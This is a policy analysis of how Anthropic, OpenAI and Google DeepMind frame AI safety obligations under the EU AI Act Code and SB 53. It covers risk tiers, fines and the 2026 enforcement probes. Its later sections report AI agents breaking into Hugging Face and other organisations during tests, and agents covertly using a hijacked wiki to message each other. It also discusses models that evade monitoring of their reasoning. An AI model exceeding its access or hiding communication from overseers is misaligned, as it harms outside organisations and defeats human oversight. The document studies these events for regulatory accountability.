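The new Risk Reports are the most useful addition. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risks, including those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also explain in them why it decided to go ahead. If that decision depends partly on comparing its models with competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. But outside review was compulsory only for highly capable models whose reports contained significant redactions, and Anthropic's models did not yet require it in February.

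Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can already do so, and the clarification added no commitment. Version 3.2 was more substantial because it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

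The threshold for automated research in version 3.4 needed a detailed definition. A model reaches it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic added this explanation because readers could confuse faster progress with more productive researchers, and doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

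Williams and Freund thought that, if the core problem was collective action, Anthropic should do more to advocate stronger regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal to legally require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act. The proposal partly meets the criticism.

In Europe, though, Anthropic has already committed, under Commitment 4 of the Code, to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, regardless of what competitors do. The collective action argument could influence how Anthropic sets its criteria for acceptable risk, but a finding that the risks were unacceptable would still oblige it to withhold or restrict the model. Its commitment under the Code is now stricter on this point than its voluntary policy.

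### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about nine weeks before the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI is much clearer than Anthropic about the document's legal status. It is both OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. OpenAI must therefore have a fuller text for the AI Office, so gaps in the summary do not show that it has broken its commitment.

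OpenAI (2026) described its voluntary Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company's compliance framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The public text covers the eight items in Measure 1.1 of the Code unevenly.

| Item in Measure 1.1 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Processes and measures | A general account of risk assessment, safeguards, incident response and security |
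| Trigger points | Two examples, without a schedule or justification |
| Acceptance criteria and tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Mitigations for each tier | None assigned to particular tiers |
| Timeline estimates | None |
| Outside influence on decisions | Experts "may" advise; no fixed procedure |
| Responsibility | The board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight for EU purposes; more detail in the Preparedness Framework |
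| Updates | Who can propose changes and which boards see them, but not whose approval is final |

The tiers are the strongest part. A model in the top cyber-offence tier can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The middle CBRN tier covers models that meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats, and keeps the Preparedness Framework's comparison with the tools available in 2021. Again, no tier specifically covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

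The loss-of-control tiers cover much more than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which had thresholds only for AI self-improvement. A model in the middle tier matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, but they address a gap that existed when the Code appeared.

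OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds "measurable", but does not publish the measurements. Before a release, it compares a model's test results with levels set in advance, then makes a "holistic judgment" using other evidence. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out. The Code requires at least one tier for each risk that the company's models have not yet reached. OpenAI does not state in the document which tiers its models have reached, so readers cannot use it to check whether OpenAI meets this requirement.

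**Harmful manipulation.** OpenAI gives harmful manipulation a heading and a short paragraph, but no tier. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It reasoned similarly when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition that a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. Under the Code, however, monitoring does not replace a tier. The paragraph refers to "this risk tier", so the unredacted Framework may contain one.

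**Trigger points and timelines.** OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has materially changed. These triggers give little early warning during development, and the wording does not oblige OpenAI to run any evaluation. The lack of forecasts for when models will reach future capabilities is easier to defend, since those dates could reveal product plans and a company may remove sensitive commercial information from its public summary. Publishing a general rule for when OpenAI tests its models seems less likely to reveal secrets.

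**Mitigations.** OpenAI lists methods such as automated monitoring and investigations, but does not match any of them to a tier. It also commits to withholding a model if the remaining risk is too high. The security chapter is more concrete and includes encrypting weights, requiring several people to approve access, and screening staff. The Code requires a Security Goal that identifies the outside attackers a company intends to keep out. OpenAI says that its measures meet the security goals "described above", but the preceding text does not identify those attackers.

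OpenAI's processes apply to its released models and "in some cases" to internal models, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A Framework under the Code has to cover models in development and in-house use more generally. The limited treatment of internal models probably reflects SB 53, and the full EU text may be broader.

Some of the promises about later reviews are also looser than the Code. The Code normally requires companies to update the Model Reports on their most capable models every six months, but OpenAI commits only to "determine whether" to update them. The Code lets a company skip the update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, while OpenAI's condition is only that the capabilities have not "materially" changed. Under that wording, OpenAI could give a model powerful new tools and still skip the regular update, although elsewhere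 it lists riskier integrations as a possible reason for an early one.

OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, and gives the subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". This identifies the company that has to comply. But under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's central leadership decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Irish board can affect that decision only if it receives the evidence in time and has some power to object, and the public text describes neither.

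OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its framework, and material changes go to the Irish board and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight". Here too, OpenAI does not say whether either body must approve a change. This matters in the EU because the deadline for giving the AI Office access to an update starts when the update is confirmed. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The Code sets no deadline for publication, so the promise probably comes from SB 53.

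### Google DeepMind's single framework

Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of the company's framework on 22 September 2025. This version covered a wider set of risks, now including harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. In July it was still the latest version on the company's list, which included no separate compliance document. The company may still have a confidential Framework for the AI Office, since the Code does not always require publication.

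In version 3.1, Google DeepMind does not mention the Code, and its only reference to SB 53 is a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement. But the company seems to have written at least part of this version with the Code in mind. It will review its framework every year, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Measure 1.3 of the Code sets almost exactly the same test. A new security standard, "Security Level 2+", addresses insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing, the same attackers that a signatory's Security Goal must cover.

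Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation is the clearest advance since mid-2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for it. Outsiders can still question the published definition, whereas OpenAI has published only its reasons for caution.

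Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers smaller-scale CBRN attacks. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. The company will periodically assess the misalignment risk from such models, including in high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. Placing the undermining of human control in the less serious category is odd, though Google DeepMind keeps two higher levels for AI research, at which it thinks misalignment could cause severe harm.

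The testing schedule is also more specific than in version 2.0, which committed the company only to "regular" evaluations. Google DeepMind now does a full assessment before the first external release of a frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. After each round of post-training, it checks whether the new version has improved enough to need another full assessment. These checks resemble the Code's trigger points, but they would not detect a jump in ability during the main training run.

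Other parts would lack detail if the document served as an EU Framework. It does not forecast when models will reach the next level, and Google DeepMind may decide on specific mitigations only when a model reaches one. In the three-sentence governance section, the company says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", which is close to the Code's own wording. The section names no post or committee, whereas version 2.0 mentioned three councils. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the framework as improved overall, but finds this section thin and outside accountability limited.

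The rules for accepting risk leave considerable room for judgement. Google DeepMind may consider whether a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. It can also accept weaker protection of the weights if it decides the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. The AI Office has since told signatories to use such comparisons only in exceptional circumstances, so these passages may need revision if they also appear in the company's EU Framework.

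Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still assesses a new model against both kinds of capability level and includes sections on independent outside testing. Its title closely resembles the Code's "Safety and Security Model Report". The company therefore seems to use the same system for its public reports and at least some of its legal obligations.

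### Other signatories

Less is public about the other signatories. METR counted twelve AI developers with published safety policies in December 2025, the same number as in March. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, published a risk management framework on 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A published policy is not necessarily the company's Framework under the Code, and a signatory with no public document may still have given the AI Office a Framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published policies how many signatories have met Commitment 1.

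### Does the split protect ambition or reduce the legal text?

Keeping two documents helps a company that wants to promise more than the law requires. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found several small breaches. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic published these failures, judged that they posed minimal risk, and made the policy more flexible. If the same promises had been in an SB 53 framework, the company might have faced a penalty for breaking them. That risk would have given it a good reason to make less precise promises or to look less carefully for breaches.

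A separate voluntary policy avoids this problem. Anthropic's roadmap, for example, sets public goals that the company calls "nonbinding" and promises to grade itself on. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme find. The company's lawyers would probably not let it guarantee that result. OpenAI likewise wants to use its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current law, and to keep developing it as the science improves.

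The drawback is that a company can put its ambitious promises where nobody can enforce them and include only the minimum in the legal text. OpenAI writes that its compliance framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the vague passages on testing and outside experts fit that description. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework tied safeguards to its High and Critical levels. The compliance framework has roughly matching tiers but omits those safeguards.

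Anthropic's record is also a problem for the more favourable reading, because separating its voluntary policy from its compliance framework protected the policy from legal risk but did not keep it ambitious. In its announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later, partly because of competition, it dropped its best-known commitment. It explained its decision publicly, but SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy.

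The law has, however, broadened the range of risks that both companies' frameworks cover on paper. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation and more kinds of loss of control than version 2 of its Preparedness Framework did, and it applies to much smaller disasters. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence and nuclear and radiological threats, none of which has a threshold in version 3 of its voluntary policy. But the public texts lack detail about what happens when a model reaches a tier.

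Google DeepMind's example suggests that the split is not the main cause of vague wording. Its single framework also often uses "may" and "where appropriate", and the first version was already cautious in 2024, before either law applied. A company with one document has a reason to write all of it cautiously, while a company with two can be specific in one of them.

The second reading fits OpenAI's public text better than the first, while Anthropic's case is mixed. Much depends on which law sets the minimum. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, found that the US state frontier AI laws that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice. A document that met only SB 53 could therefore largely describe what the companies were already doing.

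The Code requires a Framework to be at least state of the art, which means going beyond best practice. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as reflecting what best practices "should be", even where they go beyond the law. If that policy has a better way to assess or control a risk than the company's EU Framework, the AI Office could reasonably ask why the Framework leaves it out. A signatory can keep its most ambitious goals in a separate document, but would struggle to justify a Framework less advanced than its own voluntary policy.

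## What binds and what stays discretionary

Suppose the invented company from the cyber offence entry makes three promises in its Framework: to protect its model weights against theft, to assess the Framework every 12 months, and to run its hacking tests at least every three months. These promises differ in legal force. The AI Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to have adequate cybersecurity. The yearly assessment comes from the Code, so it applies only to signatories. The company chose the three-month interval itself and could have chosen another.

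### Three layers of obligation

| | Article 55 of the AI Act | The Code | The company's own promises in its Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every provider of a systemic-risk model | Signatories | The signatory that wrote them |
| How a company can escape the obligation | By keeping such models off the EU market | By not signing, and showing compliance in another way | By updating the Framework, with reasons |
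| What a breach leads to | Demands for corrective measures, restriction or recall of the model, fines | No penalty of its own; a weaker case for compliance and closer scrutiny | An entry in the next Framework assessment and, if more breaches are likely, a remediation plan |

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories "will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework", so a signatory that breaks its own Framework also breaks the Code. However, a breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the AI Act.

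If the company runs its hacking tests a month late, for example, it has broken both its Framework and the Code, and must record the breach. It has also infringed Article 55 if the delay left its risk assessment inadequate. If the model had barely changed and the late tests found nothing new, an infringement would be hard to show. But if customers spent that month using a dangerous ability the tests would have caught, the Commission could argue that the company had failed to assess and mitigate the risk. It could also cite the Framework against the company, which had justified three months there as the longest interval it considered safe.

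A voluntary promise can also gain legal force later. If a provider offers mitigation measures during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, Article 93(3) of the Act lets the Commission make the offer binding. A company that promised in its Framework to check customers' identities could become legally obliged to do so if it offered those checks in the dialogue.

### When the Commission can impose a fine

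*Article 101* of the AI Act (the European Commission's consolidated text) sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover.

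The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

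The list of grounds for fines does not include breaking the Code or a Framework. However, a company that knowingly sends an outdated Framework in response to a formal Commission request under Article 91 risks a fine, even if its models are safe. It's less clear whether this ground covers a misleading Framework that a signatory submits only because of the Code, since the provision seems to be about replies to requests. The Commission can avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the Framework.

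A Framework can also help show negligence. If a company forecast that its next model would probably reach a dangerous tier by August, described the safeguards that tier needed, and then released the model in September without them, it could hardly claim the danger was unforeseeable. A company that had followed a careful Framework would have a much better defence if something still went wrong.

Article 101 requires the Commission, when setting a fine, to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and to take into account commitments made in codes of practice, but it does not specify whether such commitments should lower the fine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat them as a possible mitigating factor, but only if the company has implemented them. A company that signed the Code and then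 ignored it could therefore expect little leniency. The wording of the Act might also allow the Commission to count the broken commitment against the company, though the guidelines do not suggest this.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court, rather than the AI Office, therefore ultimately decides what Article 55 requires.

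### Signatories and non-signatories

The guidelines set out what the European Commission expects from each group. They are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of Code-focused enforcement for that chapter's obligations.

A provider that has not signed the Code has to report to the AI Office on how it complies with the Act. The guidelines suggest a "gap analysis" that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. They also warn that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how it works.

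A gap analysis would have to cover Commitment 1 and explain what the company does in place of a Framework. Meta, for example, could point to its own safety policy and argue that it achieves the same result. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that rejected it, because they have to explain how their own measures compare with it.

Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the Act. The complaint must allege an infringement of the Act, so a business complaining that a provider broke its Framework would need to show why this also breached Article 55.

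### The fixed and the discretionary demands

The Code fixes some parts of the Framework duty completely and leaves others almost entirely to the signatory. Most requirements combine fixed and discretionary elements.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| The document | A signatory must have one with the listed contents, on time | Its length, structure and much of its detail |
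| Tiers | They cover the four specified risks, rest on capabilities, are measurable, and include one not yet reached | Where each tier lies |
| Mitigations | A high-level description for each tier | Which mitigations are sufficient |
| Trigger points | A description and justification | Which events or intervals to use, and which tests to run |
| Forecasts | An estimate for each risk with tiers, with assumptions and uncertainties | The method, the dates and the width of the range |
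| Decisions to proceed | Only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The criteria, the size of the margin and who decides |
| Updates | A version number, a date and a changelog with reasons | Who approves them |
| Framework assessment | Every 12 months or sooner, covering adequacy and adherence | Who carries it out and how thoroughly |
| AI Office access | The unredacted text within five business days of confirmation | Nothing, once the company has confirmed the text |
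| Publication | A summary, if necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | Initially, whether it is necessary and what to remove |

The AI Office can check most of the fixed requirements by looking at a Framework's dates and contents. It can see within minutes that a Framework arrived three weeks late or has no tier for harmful manipulation. To judge whether a tier is set at the right level, it needs people who understand both the models and the risks.

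The Code's fixed requirements are also, on the whole, the ones with the least basis in the Act. A late Framework is easy to prove but hard to punish, because the Act does not require a Framework. If a company sets a risk tier too high and releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the error is much harder to prove, but Article 55 clearly covers it. The Commission's strongest powers therefore apply mainly where the company has the most discretion.

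### How "appropriate" and "state of the art" limit the company's choices

The Code uses the word "appropriate" for many of the decisions it leaves to companies, such as their tiers, safety margins and trigger points. Its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A cheap and convenient measure that does not control the risk would fail this test, even if the company sincerely believed it was adequate.

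Under one of the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Suppose the best available test of hacking ability is a simulated company network, and a signatory wants to use a multiple-choice quiz instead. The quiz may be enough if the model can't answer even the basic questions, but if the model gets nearly everything right, the quiz hasn't ruled out the risk and the signatory needs the better test.

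Companies may use an unusual method if they can show that it works at least as well. Whichever method they choose, they must be able to give the AI Office their reasons on request. The standard rises over time, so a Framework that was state of the art in 2025 could fall short in 2027 if it isn't updated.

"State of the art" limits a company's choice of methods more than its choice of how much risk to accept. Researchers can show that one test detects dangerous abilities better than another, but they can't show in the same way that a 2 per cent chance of a serious attack is acceptable and a 3 per cent chance is not. The Office therefore has to rely more on comparing companies when it judges how much risk they accept. It can make these comparisons because it has the unredacted Framework of every signatory that has submitted one.

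### Could a company loosen a tier because a rival released a similar model?

The voluntary frameworks of 2025 made allowances for competitors' releases in various ways, but the Code has no general clause that does so. Measures 1.3, 4.1 and 4.2 mainly determine whether a signatory may loosen a tier in response to a competitor's release.

Suppose that in June 2028 the invented company has a new model that solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert 42 hours. The model has reached Tier 2, which starts at 40 hours, so the company may offer the model's advanced hacking abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. A rival then releases a model that solves 45-hour challenges, without checking its customers. The company wants to raise the start of Tier 2 to 100 hours and apply the Tier 2 mitigations from 50 hours instead of 20, which would exempt its new model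 from customer checks.

Measure 1.3 does not prohibit looser tiers, but the company would have to give its reasons in the changelog, and the new Framework would still have to be at least state of the art. The company would find it difficult to argue that the Framework met that standard if other leading companies still checked their customers at 40 hours.

The rival's release may also give the company grounds for an early Framework assessment, since it could materially change the risks from the company's own model. That assessment may show that the company should tighten its safeguards rather than loosen them, because attackers who can combine two strong models may be more dangerous than attackers with one.

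**Measure 4.1** is a bigger obstacle. The company has to base its tiers on what a model can do, and the rival's release has not changed that for the company's model. The company originally chose 40 hours because a week of expert work is enough for a multi-stage attack. That is still true, so the company would need a new argument that a model with this ability no longer needs the safeguards. It must also justify how the new tier "ensures" that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable.

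A company's best argument is that attackers would use a rival's model instead, so releasing its own would cause little additional harm. Other parts of the Code give this argument some support. Signatories may study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk, and the Code lists the balance between attack and defence among the possible sources of risk.

But every company can make the same argument. Suppose either model alone would enable 10 serious attacks a year, and both together would enable 12, because most attackers need only one. Each company could claim that its own model adds just two attacks. Together they would account for four, and nobody would take responsibility for the other eight. The phrase "stemming from the model" fits better with counting all the attacks a company's model helps carry out. The rival might also add customer checks a week later,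 and the safety margin has to allow for such changes.

If a company has not found the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again. This list is not exhaustive, but rewriting the criteria for acceptable risk would be an odd addition, because it would change the standard without reducing the risk. It would look especially bad if the company did this after finding that its own model was over the limit.

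The answer would partly change if the rival had made its model's weights available for anyone to download. Under Commitment 6, a model is exempt from the Code's security measures if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. If the company's model were weaker overall than the rival's, the company could drop the Code's protections against theft for that model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A model with similar capabilities would not qualify, and the exemption does not cover safety mitigations such as customer checks. The drafters therefore considered what happens when a rival releases a stronger model and made an exception only for security, which suggests, but does not prove, that they did not intend a general exception.

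The company also could not easily treat the rival's model as a "safe reference model", because it would rarely know enough about that model. Even if it could, this status would reduce some testing and publication duties but would not change where a tier is set.

A signatory can loosen a tier only if it can show that its own model would still be acceptably safe. A rival's release can be part of the evidence but is not sufficient. In July 2026 the AI Office accepted such reasoning in exceptional circumstances, so there is limited room for it. One of the Code's recitals requires signatories to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance on the Act, so a formal definition of "exceptional" would carry considerable weight.

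### The objection that companies write their own criteria

In November 2026, Martino Lena objected that the Code asks companies to justify conduct and criteria that they set themselves. She acknowledged that companies must justify their criteria for risk tiers, but pointed out that they still decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify.

One of her examples concerns OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. But OpenAI disclosed it without distinguishing it from a purely technical decision.

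How a company counts refusals can determine whether a model reaches a tier, even though the Framework's definition of the tier stays the same. In the invented entry, Tier 3 begins when a model breaks into a defended network in at least ten of 20 attempts. Suppose a model succeeds eight times, fails eight times and refuses four times. If refusals count as successes, its score is 12 and it has reached the tier. If they count as failures, its score is eight and the company can release it with fewer safeguards.

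Martino Lena also notes that OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests can show how much harder monitoring has become, but not how much added difficulty a company should accept. She thinks such decisions may all be defensible, but that regulators should specify exactly where companies have to justify them.

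The usual reply is that fixed thresholds would go out of date quickly. METR, for instance, added a second, much higher cyber tier to its example Framework only three months after the first version. If the EU had written the lower figure into law, every leading model might soon have passed it, and it would no longer have been useful for telling dangerous models from ordinary ones. Martino Lena herself concedes that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target because the technology moves so fast. The Code also requires a company to justify its criteria to a regulator that can ask for more information, test the model and, if it finds a breach of the Act, fine the company.

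This reply defends flexible thresholds well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A duty to give reasons restrains a company only if somebody examines the reasons and can reject them, and the Code does not require the AI Office to respond to a Framework. There are also options between thresholds fixed in law and thresholds each company sets alone. The Office could publish reference levels for each specified risk, revise them every year, and ask companies that depart from them to explain why, all without rewriting the Code.

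A related complaint is that the regulator depends on companies for the facts as well as the criteria. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others. The signatories argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results. Reliance on companies for facts may be easier to fix than self-written criteria, since a test result is either accurate or not.

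### The incidents of 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its security. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model, and that they compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal evaluation. OpenAI informed the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the AI Act required it to report the incident.

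Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

A third case, discovered by outside researchers, came to light in late August. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to exchange messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because the Act requires reporting "without undue delay". It was also uncertain whether the incident was serious enough to require a report, since nobody had shown measurable harm.

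### Information requests and planned investigations

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The same day, she told the Act's Scientific Panel that the AI Office had sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

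OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. A formal request gives the Office more leverage because a company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading.

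In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details. A Commission spokesperson cited in Uuk's newsletter said the questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced formal proceedings, and a fine would still be some way off.

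### The research exemption

Any such proceedings would have to deal with the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development activity on an AI model before the model goes on the market or into service. All the known break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers argued in October that the Act therefore does not cover them. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased model, which the company said was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

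The argument that the exemption covers activity before release is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company can hardly describe a new test of a model already on the market that way. The Commission could also rely on the words "the development" in Article 55(1). If the exemption covered everything before release, those words would apply to little beyond the further development of models already on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

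The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it fits poorly when an agent accidentally escapes a closed test, even if the agent then attacks a real company.

The Commission's case seems reasonable where a released model was involved, but much less certain where none was. Timing is also a difficulty, because the Hugging Face breach took place in July, when Article 55 applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that it can't be fined for conduct before 2 August. That argument would not protect it if it continued to manage the same risks badly after that date, or gave a misleading answer to a request in October.

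The exemption matters less under the Code, which also covers models in development and in-house use. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have broken their commitments even if the Act did not apply to the tests. But the Commission could not fine them for that alone, so whether the incidents have legal consequences will depend largely on whether the exemption applies.

### Whether the cases concern the Framework

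The cases are about what the models did and how the companies contained them. None of the questions reported so far mentions the Framework by name, and there are no reports that the AI Office has accused either company of submitting its Framework late, leaving out a required item or missing a yearly assessment.

The October requests cover security, evaluation and monitoring, and a Framework has to describe a company's processes for all three. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes hostile operations by AI models, so a Framework that covered only disloyal employees would be incomplete.

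The November question about changed practices is the one most closely related to Commitment 1. Under the Code, a serious incident that probably indicates unacceptable risks is one ground for assessing a Framework early. The break-ins therefore gave OpenAI and Anthropic good reason to check whether their Frameworks were adequate and whether their staff had followed them. If the AI Office asked for these assessments, it would probably learn much of what the Commission wanted to know in November.
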